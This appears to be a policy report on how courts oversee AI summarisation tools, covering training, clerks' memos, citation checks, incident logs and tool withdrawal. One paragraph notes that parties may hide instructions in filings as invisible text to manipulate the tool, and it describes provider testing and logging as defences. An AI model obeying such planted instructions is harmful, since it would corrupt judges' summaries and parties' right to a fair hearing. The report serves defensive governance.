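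Few judges will read 40 pages of instructions for use, but a named expert can read them on the judges' behalf. If the instructions take two hours to read, 100 judges would need 200 hours. The total would be seven hours if one person at the AI desk read them and each judge spent three minutes on the one-page version. If the expert overlooks the figure for scans, the judges will miss it too, so a second reader would be worth another two hours. Smaller courts may not have an expert. Canada's Action Committee (2026), which keeps a public repository of courts' AI initiatives, found in its consultations that resources were among the difficulties. Courts that use the same tool could share one expert and one page.

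The tool's user may also be a clerk. In a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI. A clerk who turns a summary into a memo removes the version number and the warning at the foot of the summary, so the judge reads what looks like a colleague's work. A rule that such memos name the tool would take one line of text.

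Training has the best evidence, since Pakistani judges who took a course on their tool's limits chose safer tasks for it. That course was far longer than anything Article 4 would compel. Colombia offered its judicial staff a course on AI in 2024, and Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed 1,391 of them at the start and 824 at the end. A court that evaluates its own course this way should compare the same people's answers at the start and end, because those who drop out may have the heaviest caseloads. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts contain 15 principles and recommendations for the whole lifecycle, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025).

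Software can do some of the checking. CEPEJ recommends that systems validate legal citations automatically, draw only on certified official sources and raise an alert when they cannot verify a generated passage. A citation check would catch an invented precedent even when the judge is busy, but it would miss a real precedent that is irrelevant or a defence that the summary left out. A short page should therefore use its space to warn about those errors.

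### Incidents and withdrawal

Suppose a respondent complains that the court ignored her letter. The AI desk looks up her case in the log and finds that the tool extracted only six words from the letter, all from a typed stamp. The desk then searches the log for other scans from which the tool extracted fewer than 20 words, and finds them in 45 of the 1,200 files that included scans. Staff read all 45 files and find three in which the judge had not dealt with a defence. Without a record of what the tool extracted, they would have had to read all 1,200. The court can write to the three respondents, but whether it can reopen their cases depends on procedural law. CEPEJ wants the state to be liable for such harm and unable to use the complexity of the technology as an excuse.

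Parties can also cause incidents by hiding instructions in documents as invisible text. CEPEJ warns of this, and the new Canadian guidelines address the same kind of attack. The administration needs the provider to test for such attacks and the log to record what text the tool received. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) guidance directs judges in England and Wales to report a data incident if they accidentally enter private information into a public tool.

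Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The article does not mention switching off only part of a system, such as the part that reads scans. A court administration might therefore hesitate to find a risk, because it would also lose the tool for typed files. A contract that lets the court disable functions separately would make it easier to act early, before the fault is serious enough for the duty to apply.

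Brazil has the clearest procedure for retiring a tool. When a court finds discriminatory bias, it must correct or suspend the tool. If it cannot remove the bias, it must discontinue the tool, cancel its registration on Sinapses and write a report on what it did and why, which may go to independent researchers. When a tool turns out to fall under one of the bans, the court records its reasons on Sinapses so that the national committee can try to prevent other cases. A court considering buying a similar tool could learn more from a discontinuation report than from the provider's documents, because providers have little reason to publish why a customer stopped using their tool.

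Summaries the tool has already written will still be in pending files after the court withdraws it. The administration should mark each summary with the date and reason for the withdrawal, because a judge who opens the file two months later may not have read the notice.
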